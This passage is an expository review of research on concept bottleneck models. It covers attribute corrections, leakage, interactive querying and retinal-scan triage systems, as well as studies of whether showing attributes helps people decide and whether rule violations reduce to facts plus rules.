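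How much corrections help depends on how the model was trained. With all ten attributes corrected, the independently trained model was the most accurate, although it had been slightly worse than the others without corrections. Its combining rule had learned from recorded values, which are what a correction supplies. Corrections made the jointly trained model that gave little weight to attribute errors slightly worse. They also helped less when the combining rule was a weighted sum instead of a small network, which Koh and colleagues could not explain.

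On bird photographs, the program corrected related attributes together, since a person who says a wing is red has also said that it isn't black. It didn't correct attributes of hidden body parts. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after the program had corrected several groups of attributes. It picked the groups at random, so many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird.

These results may be optimistic, because the species-level bird labels and the zeros filled in for some x-rays can reveal part of the answer. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but they say that showing this would require studies with real people.

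Real people also make mistakes. The table shows the accuracy of Skirzyński and colleagues' standard attribute model on the robots after corrections from three sources.

| Source of corrections | No corrections | Up to 1 attribute | Up to 3 attributes | All uncertain attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
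| Language model, right about 80% of the time | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The simulated expert helped most when it checked only one attribute per robot. The system selected the attribute most likely to change the prediction, which was often one the detector predicted poorly. Further checks probably replaced many values that the detector already had right, and the expert got a fifth of them wrong. A reviewer should therefore correct only the attributes they can judge more reliably than the detector.

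### Choosing which attribute to check

Few users have time to check 112 attributes of a bird, so some systems choose which ones to ask about. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* gives each unchecked attribute the score

α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

and asks about the one with the highest score. It then recomputes the prediction and the scores before choosing again. The developer picks the weights α, β and γ that work best on a separate set of examples.

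Uncertainty is the entropy of the detector's probability. This entropy is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. To measure influence, the system sets the attribute to each possible value, recomputes the probability of the current leading answer, and averages the results, weighted by how likely each value is. The influence is the difference between this average and the current probability.

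This measure of influence can miss attributes that matter. Suppose a model is 60% confident in its grade, and its confidence would rise to 90% if there is a spur and fall to 30% if there isn't. If both are equally likely, the average is still 60%, so the influence is zero even though checking for a spur would change the confidence by 30 percentage points either way. The uncertainty term can make up for this, and in tests on birds the two terms together worked better than either alone.

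This method did better than a fixed order of questions in the researchers' tests on birds, knee x-rays and chest x-rays. The size of the benefit is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives the improvement after five questions as 5–10% and its results section gives it as 20–25%. For the chest x-rays, the researchers consulted medical experts and assigned each attribute a cost, from 1 for those a non-expert could recognise to 10 for the most difficult. Taking these costs into account gave better results for the same total cost.

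However, the paper's own examples show that the new method can select attributes that are hard to see. For one bird, the fixed order selected the bill shape and wing colour, which were visible in the photograph. The new method selected the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. Correct answers would be useful, and in the experiment they came from species-level labels, but a user with only the photograph would have to guess. A developer could penalise attributes that are hard to see, or let the user answer "not visible".

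A system can also ask for help only when its prediction is uncertain. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this on their Sudoku task, requiring 99% of the system's verdicts to be right. When the probability that a grid was valid was too close to 50%, the system withheld its verdict and asked a person to check a few rows, columns or blocks. On blurry images, the attribute model could handle 58.8% of grids without help, compared with 4.3% for a black box.

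Having people check up to three attributes per uncertain grid raised the share of grids settled to 70.6%, and having them check all 27 raised it to 88.5%. But the additional checks took as much work as they saved. After subtracting the share of attributes that people had to check, both options saved 66.6% of the work.

### Why a correct value can make a prediction worse

Correcting an attribute can make the model's predictions less accurate, most often because of leakage. The attribute's score contains extra information, which the correction removes. Giving Skirzyński and colleagues' label-free model the true value of at most one attribute per robot lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 60.8%.

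Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for harmless leakage, sufficiency and localisation, were meant to rule out this kind of damage. Verghese and colleagues prove that they don't. Their counterexample has one named attribute C and one relevant factor U that nobody has labelled. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and the outcome is

Y = C + bU

where b is a number greater than 1. The detector's value for the attribute, Ĉ, is wrong with a small probability p. The residual channel doesn't store U directly. It stores Z, which is 0 if Ĉ and U are equal and 1 if they differ. The combining rule recovers U by comparing Z with the attribute value: if Z is 0, U must equal the attribute, and if Z is 1, it must be the opposite.

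Suppose b is 10, C is 1 and U is 0, so the outcome is 1. If the detector wrongly reports the attribute as 0, which matches U, then Z is 0. The combining rule correctly computes U as 0 and predicts 0 + 10 × 0 = 0, which is off by 1. A user then corrects the attribute to 1, but Z stays at 0. The rule now computes U as 1 and predicts 1 + 10 × 1 = 11, which is off by 10.

The same thing happens whenever the detector is wrong. Before correction, the squared error is 1 in a share p of cases, so the average is p. After correction, it is b² in the same cases, so the average rises by

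b²p − p = (b² − 1)p

Localisation holds exactly in this example. Sufficiency nearly holds, because someone who knows the true attribute can work out U from Z except when the detector was wrong. If p is 0.01, Z lacks only about 0.08 of the 1 bit of information about U. A small enough p brings sufficiency arbitrarily close to exact, and a large enough b then makes the harm arbitrarily large.

Calling the harm "large" needs some context, because increasing b also stretches the scale of the outcome. On a fixed scale, such as knee grades from 0 to 3, the harm in this example would shrink along with p. More importantly, every correction of a real mistake makes the prediction worse, even though the model satisfies one condition exactly and the other almost exactly. The conditions concern what information the model stores and where, not how the combining rule responds when one part changes and the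 rest stays the same.

### Training a model to accept partial corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga's proposed penalty applies to errors that remain when every attribute has its true value. Users usually correct only a few attributes, and the penalty doesn't cover these partly corrected cases.

Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty for corrections that make things worse. At each training step, the program picks a random set S of attributes to correct, then one more attribute i. It measures the prediction loss ℓ before and after correcting i, and adds

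max(0, ℓ(S and i) − ℓ(S))

to the training loss. This is zero if the additional correction helps or makes no difference. The attribute scores stay fixed while the program applies this penalty, so training can't reduce it by distorting them. It has to change the residual channel or the combining rule instead. If no additional correction ever raised the average loss, no combination of corrections could be harmful on average.

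In simulations with five labelled attributes, the researchers could test every possible order of corrections. Without either penalty, 84% of the orders at some point raised the loss above its level before any corrections. They then trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird attributes, each with a residual channel, and tested 512 random orders of correction. The table shows the averages. A positive change in loss means the predictions got worse.

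| Measure | No penalty | Penalty with all attributes corrected | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in loss after correcting all attributes | 0.0198 | −0.0019 | – |
| Largest rise in loss along the way | – | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders with a harmful step | – | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Species named correctly | 77.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Attribute error (mean squared) | 0.141 | 0.156 | 0.146 |

With only Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting everything helped, but nearly every order of corrections made the model worse than at the start at some point along the way. The new penalty nearly halved the share of such orders and removed most of the harm, while barely reducing accuracy. However, the 91.2% figure counts any increase in loss, however small, and most increases were tiny. The figures don't show how often a correction changed a right answer into a wrong one.

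Harm was more common when the labelled attributes left out more of the information needed to identify the species, and most real attribute sets are incomplete. Verghese and colleagues also note that users don't choose attributes at random, so a model trained on random orders may be less well prepared for their corrections.

### Two-stage systems in eye clinics

Eye hospitals use optical coherence tomography, a three-dimensional scan of the retina, to decide which patients need urgent treatment. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-stage system for this, built at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London with the AI company DeepMind. The first network turns the scan into a tissue map that labels each region as one of 15 types, including normal anatomy, signs of disease and flaws in the image. The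 second network uses only this map to predict diagnoses and recommend an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only.

The map works like a set of attributes with locations. A specialist can check a region marked as fluid against the scan. But the combining rule is a neural network, so the specialist can't follow every step from the map to the diagnosis. The system uses five copies of the mapping network, and their maps differ where the scan is ambiguous. These differences show a reviewer where to look more carefully.

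De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 patients whose correct referral was known from their later records. It was wrong in 5.5% of cases, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best of eight specialists and optometrists working from the scan alone. It never recommended observation for a patient who needed urgent referral. A network that predicted the referral directly from the scan also had an error rate of 5.5%, so using the tissue map did not reduce accuracy. The map also made the system easier to adapt to a new type of scanner, because the developers had to retrain only the mapping network.

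The system did much worse in a later trial, HERMES, which tested it on patients from high-street optometry practices (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease*). It could process scans from only 204 of 396 participants, partly because it supported scanners from just two manufacturers. It identified 96% of the patients who needed a referral, but it also recommended referral for 80% of those who didn't. For urgent referrals, it identified 74% of the patients who needed one and ruled out 90% of those who didn't.

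The trial's longer report, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (2025), helps explain the unnecessary referrals. When the researchers judged the system by its own preset referral rules instead of by clinicians' decisions, every referral it recommended was justified, so the main problem was probably the rules rather than misread scans. Clinicians also considered the patient's history and preferences, which the system didn't have. Correcting the tissue map would not have fixed this, because even an accurate map can lead to a referral that a clinician considers unnecessary.

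Showing clinicians the map doesn't guarantee that they will catch errors either. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues, 2024), which used deliberately difficult cases, optometrists agreed with the reference diagnosis less often when they saw the map as well as the system's diagnosis.

IDx-DR, another two-stage system in clinical use, looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Separate detectors look for signs such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and a second algorithm combines their outputs. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it at ten primary care sites. Among the 819 patients with usable results, it detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The US Food and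 Drug Administration then authorised it to give results without a clinician's review, the first such authorisation in any field of medicine.

Separate detectors can also help researchers explain errors. IDx-DR raised fewer false alarms in patients over 65. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that this is because a membrane in younger people's eyes often reflects light strongly, and the system can mistake the reflections for fatty deposits. A developer could test this by auditing the fatty-deposit detector on younger patients.

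### Recorded answers without human labels

Skirzyński and colleagues point out that a system in which a language model answers fixed questions and a rule combines the answers is also a concept bottleneck model. Its developer can audit and correct the answers in the same way, but only if people have also answered the questions.

Suppose a moderation system records "targets a protected group: yes" and "conveys abuse: no" for a comment, and it labels a comment hate speech only if both answers are yes. The record shows that the answer about abuse kept the comment from being labeled hate speech, but a reviewer still has to read the comment to check whether that answer was right.

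Human labels for the verdict alone are not enough to check the answers. If the comment was abusive but aimed at plumbers, both recorded answers are wrong, even though the verdict "not hate speech" is right.

Appeals provide some human answers, but they are a biased sample. People have a reason to complain when a platform removes their posts, so appeals reveal many false alarms and few missed cases. A random sample avoids this bias. For 200 comments with two questions each, it requires 400 human answers, or 800 if a second person also answers every question to measure agreement.

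That second set of answers matters when the questions require judgement. The two researchers who labelled Bogani and colleagues' emails agreed on only 74% of the answers. With that much disagreement, an audit can't establish that a detector's error rate is 5%, because the result depends on whose answers count as correct.

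## Do people decide better when they see the attributes?

In most experiments on correcting attributes, a program supplied the corrections. A real user has to decide whether to check an attribute, and may then judge it wrongly. Researchers usually hope for complementary performance, in which a person using an AI system makes better decisions than either would alone.

### Checking an answer instead of finding it

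Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the system's answer. Suppose a system reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws its path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. By contrast, highlighting the praise in a film review may show why the system called the review positive, but the person still has to read the rest to find out whether it is.

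If checking is reliable, even a poor system can help. Fok and Weld give the example of someone who is right 80% of the time alone and uses a system that is right only 10% of the time. If the explanations always reveal whether the system is right, the person can accept its correct answers and answer the rest alone, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Fok and Weld also sorted 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and all five showed complementary performance. None of the other 24 showed a benefit that clearly came from the explanation. But Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification themselves, after the results were published, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

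Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea in five experiments with 731 people. They suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and accept the system's answer when checking isn't worth it. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

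Highlighting the AI's path reduced over-reliance in mazes 50 squares wide, but made no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, which people could solve more easily themselves. Describing the path in words ("left, up, right") did not help in mazes of any size. When the highlighted line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people used this version. Paying people 50 cents for each correct maze instead of 1 cent also reduced over-reliance.

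A list of attributes is weaker evidence than a path through a maze, because a valid path proves that the exit is right. Confirming "bone spur present" verifies only one input to the arthritis grade, and even a fully correct list can lead to the wrong grade if it leaves out attributes that matter.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues tested whether attributes help people decide in two studies. In the first, 363 people each classified ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people each classified ten bird photographs as showing a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. The researchers expected the emails to be familiar but some of their attributes to be vague, and the sparrows to be unfamiliar but their attributes easy to see.

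Participants received one of four levels of support:

- no support
- the model's predicted label
- the label and six attributes, shown in blue if the model had detected them and in grey if it had not
- the same display, but with attributes that people could click to change, which updated the prediction.

Each participant saw eight items that the model had classified correctly and two that it had misclassified, so the model was right 80% of the time. They did not find out whether their answers were right. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

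| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Attributes shown | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Attributes editable | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the two columns before them, and rounding could shift them by four or five percentage points.

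With emails, all three kinds of support significantly improved accuracy, and none was significantly better than another. With sparrows, only the two groups that saw attributes did significantly better than people without support. Those two groups did not differ significantly from the label-only group, so the result doesn't show that attributes help more than the label alone.

Attributes seemed to help people resist the model's mistakes on emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw attributes they could not edit were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. People without support did about as well as those who saw the attributes, so the attributes mainly undid the harm of a misleading label. The result is suggestive at best, because it barely reached significance, the pool contained only six misclassified emails, and the group that could edit attributes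 did not show a significant benefit.

In the sparrow study, however, people who saw attributes were no better at noticing when the model misidentified a bird than people who saw only the label. Both groups seem to have done worse on these birds than people without support. The attributes may have made people more willing to accept the model's predictions in general, which helps when the model is right 80% of the time.

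### Does editing the attributes help?

The study's strongest claim is that people who interact with the attributes outperform people who see only the label. In the sparrow study, people who could edit attributes were right 83% of the time, not significantly more than the 79% for people who saw only the label. But 30 of the 86 people who could edit attributes never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, the group's accuracy rose to 86%, and its advantage over the label-only group became just significant (p = 0.049).

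Excluding people who didn't click on attributes undoes the random assignment that made the groups comparable. Those who clicked are probably more careful or motivated, and they might have done better with any kind of support. The label-only group had no attributes to click, so its less motivated members couldn't be identified this way and stayed in.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is unlikely to explain the whole result, because excluding the equivalent people from the email study did not produce a comparable improvement. Their supplementary tables only partly support this. The exclusion raised the editing group's odds of being right from 1.4 to 1.9 times those of the label-only group in the sparrow study, and from about 1.1 to 1.4 times in the email study. The odds rose less in the email study, but they still rose, as one would expect if the people who edit are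 simply more careful.

The gain in the sparrow study also doesn't show that editing helps people catch errors. Bogani and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to photographs that the model got wrong, where excluding the non-editors raised accuracy from 60% to 65%. But the model got only two photographs in ten wrong. The smaller rise on the photographs it got right, from 89% to 91%, probably contributed more to the total, and the editors did significantly better than the label-only group only on those photographs.

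Participants were also more accurate on photographs where they made an edit (88%) than on the others (79%). This comparison has the same weakness, since people chose which photographs to edit. A better test would randomly assign some participants to a group that must review every attribute, then compare all of that group with all of the label-only group.

Two other features of the sparrow study could have hidden a real benefit. Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. The group without support lost the most people and the editing group lost the fewest, so the editing group probably kept more inattentive members. Some attributes also had misleading names. The detector for "crested head" responded to a brown crown, and the detector for "warm-coloured eyebrow" responded to a buff nape (the back of the neck). Someone who correctly saw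 no crest and switched that attribute off could have made the prediction worse.

There is little other evidence on editing. Bogani and colleagues report that *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) found some benefit when people used an attribute model to play blackjack, particularly when the model was not very accurate. But that study had only 13 people per group, and they had to adjust yes-or-no attributes with a sliding scale.

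### Heatmaps in age estimation

Heatmaps are even harder to use for verification, because a bright patch around the eyes doesn't show how old a face is. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) describes a randomised trial of heatmaps in which 1,058 people guessed the ages of people in photographs. Most groups saw the same neural network's prediction, and some also saw a heatmap. The heatmap came from that network, from a second network trained to rely on background brightness, or from a program that placed patches at random near the edge of the picture.

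| Support | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Prediction only | 8.4 |
| Prediction and real heatmap | 8.0 |
| Prediction and heatmap from the faulty network | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 |

Seeing the network's prediction made people more accurate, but adding any kind of heatmap made no significant difference. Faulty and random heatmaps didn't significantly reduce how closely people followed the prediction either. People rated the real heatmaps 5.4 out of 7 for being understandable and reasonable, and the random ones 4.7. Some noticed problems with the heatmaps, and one described the highlighted areas as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". People had the same average error with the real heatmap as when they saw no explanation and the network was presented as a teammate called Pat.

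The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about one year, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Chu and colleagues also gave people only a short guide to reading heatmaps. Even so, a useful explanation should help more than random patches, and the trial found no clear sign that the heatmaps did. The trial did not test attributes such as "grey hair" or "lines around the eyes", so it doesn't show whether those would have helped more.

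### How many attributes can people check?

People take longer and make more mistakes as the list of attributes to check grows. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 online workers to mark which attributes were present in photographs of places such as kitchens and bedrooms. The workers then used a weighted sum of those attributes to guess which of four labels a model had given each photograph. A comparison group saw ten example photographs for each label and no attributes.

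| Explanation | Median time per picture | Attributes recognised | Model's label guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attributes | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 attributes | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 attributes | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

"Attributes recognised" is the share of the attributes present in a picture that people marked. People spent about 2.2 seconds on each attribute when there were 8 and about 1.4 seconds when there were 32, so part of the decline may come from hurrying. Their mistakes affected the weighted sum, which often gave the wrong label the highest score. As a result, the attributes were hardly more useful than the example pictures, which took less time.

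Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 attributes, a rough guide based partly on preference. When people were offered explanations with 4 to 64 attributes and told that longer ones matched the model more often, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Recognition fell by more than ten percentage points between 8 and 16 attributes, so a shorter list is safer if people have to check every attribute. Bogani and colleagues used six partly for this reason. A longer list is practical only if the system chooses which attributes to ask about.

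The workers were guessing the model's output, not judging whether it was right. The study therefore shows how well people can read attributes and apply a combining rule. It did not test whether doing so improves their own decisions.

### Studies with dermatologists

Experts might benefit more, since they already know what the attributes mean. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that looks for attributes such as "grey patterns" and "black dots or globules in the periphery". It diagnoses melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, if it finds at least two melanoma attributes, and otherwise diagnoses a harmless mole. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed magnified images of skin first without help, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and the attributes it found.

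The clinicians' accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles, was 66.2% without help, 72.3% when they saw the system's diagnosis and 73.2% when they also saw the attributes. The gain from adding the attributes was not significant. The system alone scored 81% on its test images, so the clinicians would probably have done better by always following it.

Seeing the attributes raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%, compared with seeing the diagnosis alone. They also agreed with 68% of the system's wrong diagnoses, up from 63%, although that increase could be due to chance. More confidence without clearly better accuracy is not obviously an improvement, especially if it makes a doctor less likely to seek a second opinion.

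When clinicians diagnosed the same image without help, the attributes they gave as reasons overlapped by only 0.28 on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). This suggests that a clinician would often find the system's reasons unfamiliar. The clinicians may still have agreed about what was in the image, since two of them could both see white lines while only one thought them worth mentioning.

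A second study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a small benefit when 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with an improved system. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% when they saw only the system's diagnosis to 82.7% when they also saw the attributes. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to less than half an image per dermatologist. The result may have been better than in the first study because this system showed only the explanation it was most confident about, while the first showed every attribute it had predicted, including doubtful ones.

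However, every dermatologist saw the images with the diagnosis alone first and then saw the same images again with attributes. The second look could have improved their answers even without the attributes. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but accept that differences in effort between the two rounds could also have affected the results. A group that saw the diagnosis alone both times would have shown whether the attributes themselves helped. Without that comparison, the evidence that attributes make experts more accurate is weak. Attributes can also mislead. Carmichael and colleagues' optometrists did worse on difficult eye scans when they saw the tissue map as well as the diagnosis.

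### When attributes help

Bogani and colleagues conclude that attributes help most when people are unsure of the answer, can easily identify the attributes and actively use them. People's uncertainty seems to matter more than their inaccuracy. Unaided participants were about equally accurate on emails and sparrow photographs, but across all groups, people gave the highest confidence rating to 25% of emails and only 12% of photographs. Someone who feels certain that an email is fraudulent has little reason to study a list of attributes.

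Getting people to use the attributes is harder than displaying them. In both studies, more than a third of those who could edit attributes never did. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) notes that people can treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without examining its content. One remedy is to make people think first, for example by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that such measures make people less likely to accept wrong predictions, but also less likely to accept right ones.

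Checking the attributes is also only worthwhile if they determine the outcome well enough. When given the recorded attribute values instead of the detectors' output, Bogani and colleagues' rules for combining attributes classified 93% of emails and all of the sparrows correctly. The perfect score on sparrows was almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose attributes whose species-level labels differ between the two birds. Still, someone who checked all six attributes correctly could usually rely on the result in both tasks.

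The edits in the two studies suggest that vague attributes make that checking unreliable. With emails, people changed 22% of the attribute values that disagreed with the recorded labels and 9% of those that agreed. With sparrows, they changed 33% and 5%. Each person saw 60 values, six for each of ten items. On the test data, the detectors got about 10% of email attributes and 38% of sparrow attributes wrong. At those rates, a typical person would have corrected one wrong value in the emails and changed about five right ones. With sparrows, a typical person would have corrected seven or eight wrong values and changed two right ones.

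These estimates are rough because the items in the studies were not a random sample of the test data. They show that the sparrow detectors made far more mistakes, so people had more to correct. Like vagueness, this could explain why editing did more for sparrows. The tasks also differed in familiarity and in how easy the attributes were to check, and two studies can't separate these possible causes.

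The estimates also depend on the recorded labels being correct. Language models labeled the emails, and attributes like "time pressure" are vague, so some edits counted as mistakes may have been right.

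## Do people judge a rule broken whenever its factual conditions are met?

Developers of systems that moderate content or check compliance often assume that the facts a rule names are enough to determine whether something breaks it. Under this assumption, any comment that contains a threat breaks a forum's rule against threats. A developer can then train a detector for each fact and use if-then logic to decide whether the rule was broken.

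The logic of real policies is complicated. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides moderation policies from platforms such as Meta and YouTube into 93 conditions and 92 relations between them. For example, an exception for posts that condemn sexual violence overrides a ban on depicting it. The best of the ten vision-language models tested reached a macro-F1 of only 0.648 at identifying how the conditions relate.

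Better models could fix that, but a deeper problem would remain if people who judge violations directly reach different verdicts than the facts and the rule imply.

### Four invented codes

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this with online workers in the United States and Canada. They wrote four codes modelled on real ones. Each code listed three attributes, and any one of them was enough for a violation.

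| Code | Attributes that break it | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing for an office or school | high skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | under 8 points |
| School meals | high sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15–20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15–20 points |
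| Comments in an online forum | negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | under 8 points |

The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code. One group of workers marked which of the three attributes each item had, without being told about any rule. If a worker marked at least one attribute, the researchers counted that as a violation. A second group read the rule, judged whether each item broke it, and then marked the attributes that justified their answer. Twenty people from each group judged each item, and 3,373 people took part in the whole study.

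For all four codes, violations computed from attributes were more frequent than violations people reported directly. Suppose 12 of 20 workers mark at least one attribute in a photograph of a lunch, and 9 of 20 judge that the lunch breaks the code. The gap for that photograph is 60% − 45% = 15 percentage points. The last column of the table gives the average gap over all items.

Balagopalan and colleagues also report the average absolute gap, which ignores direction. It was about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and pets. Chance inflates this measure. If two groups of 20 had identical views and each member had a 50% chance of reporting a violation, their results would still differ by about 12 points on average. The figures in the table are a better guide because chance differences in opposite directions cancel out.

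The researchers also tested each item separately. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals, with the other two codes in between. Chance alone could explain the figure for comments, since a test at the usual 5% level can flag up to 5% of items when there is no real difference. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the figure for meals. With only 20 people per group, a gap must be roughly 30 percentage points to be significant when opinion is fairly evenly split. Among meals whose attributes people often disagreed about, 63% showed a significant difference.

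### Could something else explain the gap?

One possible cause is the any-of-three rule, under which a single careless mark counts as a violation. But the workers who judged only facts also marked 11 of the 12 individual attributes more often than those who had read the rule. So the two groups differed about the facts themselves, before any if-then logic was applied.

The workers who had read the rule gave the attributes as reasons for a verdict, so someone who had decided to let a meal pass might have been reluctant to mark "high sugar content". To check whether the order mattered, the researchers had some people mark the attributes before giving the verdict. This made no significant difference to the verdicts, and neither did asking whether an item complied with the code instead of whether it violated it. Both checks used only a subsample, so they could have missed a small effect, but one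 large enough to explain the gap for meals would probably have shown up.

Vague attributes can't explain the gap by themselves either. People disagree about how big a "large" dog is, but this disagreement should affect both groups equally, so it wouldn't make one group consistently mark more dogs as large.

The workers who had read the rule also knew more about the situation. An outfit might show a lot of skin for an office but not for a party. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore told a third group the context, such as whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", before asking them to mark the attributes. The violations computed from this group's answers still differed significantly from the direct verdicts. For meals and pets, the context made no significant difference to the factual answers. For comments, it raised the share of items with a significant difference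 from about 4% to 10%.

The groups may also have contained different kinds of people. The researchers released the tasks in batches, one condition after another, and barred workers from doing more than one condition for the same code, which is weaker than random assignment. They report that the gap remained when they controlled for age and gender, but they had this information for only some workers.

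### Models trained on the two kinds of label

Developers often train models on factual labels because these are cheap and easy to reuse. To measure the effect of this practice, Balagopalan and colleagues trained ordinary image and text models on either the computed violations or the direct verdicts. They then tested both versions on new items, treating people's direct verdicts as correct.

Models trained on computed violations were less accurate and reported more false violations for all four codes. For comments, the loss of accuracy was not significant in every test because results varied a lot between training runs. On average, using the wrong kind of label reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, switching to direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger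 language model.

These results show that one kind of label is a poor substitute for the other. They don't show which kind is right, because the researchers chose the direct verdicts as the standard.

None of the models was a concept bottleneck model, since each predicted the violation and the attributes side by side. But a bottleneck model would have the same problem. If its detectors perfectly reproduced the factual labels and its combining rule followed the code, its verdicts would be exactly the computed violations. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that developers disclose what they asked their labellers and use direct verdicts to test any system that judges violations. In the MIT News article *Study*, Zewe reports that it might help to train a model on factual labels and then adjust it with a small number of direct verdicts, though the team had not yet tried this.

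The finding also makes attribute detectors harder to audit. A reviewer who knows that the building bans large dogs will probably call fewer dogs large than one who doesn't. A detector's measured error rate can therefore depend on how much the developer tells the reviewers about the rule.

### Do people apply a higher standard of proof?

Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that normative judgement, or judging whether something breaks a rule, "cannot be neatly decomposed into factual prediction and rule application". They found that people tend to give an item the benefit of the doubt in close cases. One explanation they suggest, but did not test, is that people see a wrong description as a simple mistake but think that wrongly finding a violation could harm someone.

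A little arithmetic shows how this could produce the gap. Suppose a worker thinks that an attribute is present with probability p. If a false accusation has cost a and a missed violation has cost b, reporting a violation has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × a < p × b

which is the same as p > a ÷ (a + b). With equal costs, the worker reports anything that is more likely than not. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to two thirds. Someone who is 60% sure that a lunch is high in sugar would then mark "high sugar content" when asked only for facts, but would not report a violation.

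If this explanation is right, the judgement can still be decomposed into facts, a rule and a standard of proof. A developer could imitate it by making each detector require more certainty. The experiments compare direct verdicts with an if-then rule that has no such adjustment, so they are strong evidence against decomposing the judgement into facts and a rule alone, but much weaker evidence against decomposition in general.

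The gap was largest for meals and dogs, which counts against this explanation. If people were lenient because they don't want to harm someone, the gap should have been largest for clothing and comments, where the verdict is about a person's behaviour. This isn't decisive, because the codes also differ in how vague they are, and doubtful facts leave more room for leniency. Nobody can see sugar in a photograph, whereas obscene language is usually easy to recognise.

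### Which procedure is right?

One could also read the results as showing that people are too lenient when asked directly whether a rule was broken. If a building bans large dogs and most people would call a particular dog large, admitting it seems unfair to the owners of other large dogs. On this view, computing violations from facts applies the rule more consistently.

Other research shows that people are sometimes reluctant to say that a rule was broken even when the facts are clear. Turri and Blouw, in *Excuse Validation*, describe seven experiments about people who break a rule through no fault of their own, such as a driver who exceeds the speed limit because of a hidden fault in the speedometer. Roughly half of participants denied that the person had broken a rule. Turri and Blouw explain this as a desire to avoid indirectly blaming someone who did nothing blameworthy. But the driver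 did exceed the limit, so a system that recorded the violation and the excuse separately would describe the case more accurately.

Professional judges can also be swayed by things other than the law. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) simulated an appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetically the materials portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the decisions of GPT-4o and of students, while sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Someone who thinks sympathy has no place in an appeal will prefer the model's approach. But the most experienced participants departed from precedent, so we shouldn't assume that every departure is a mistake caused by inexperience.

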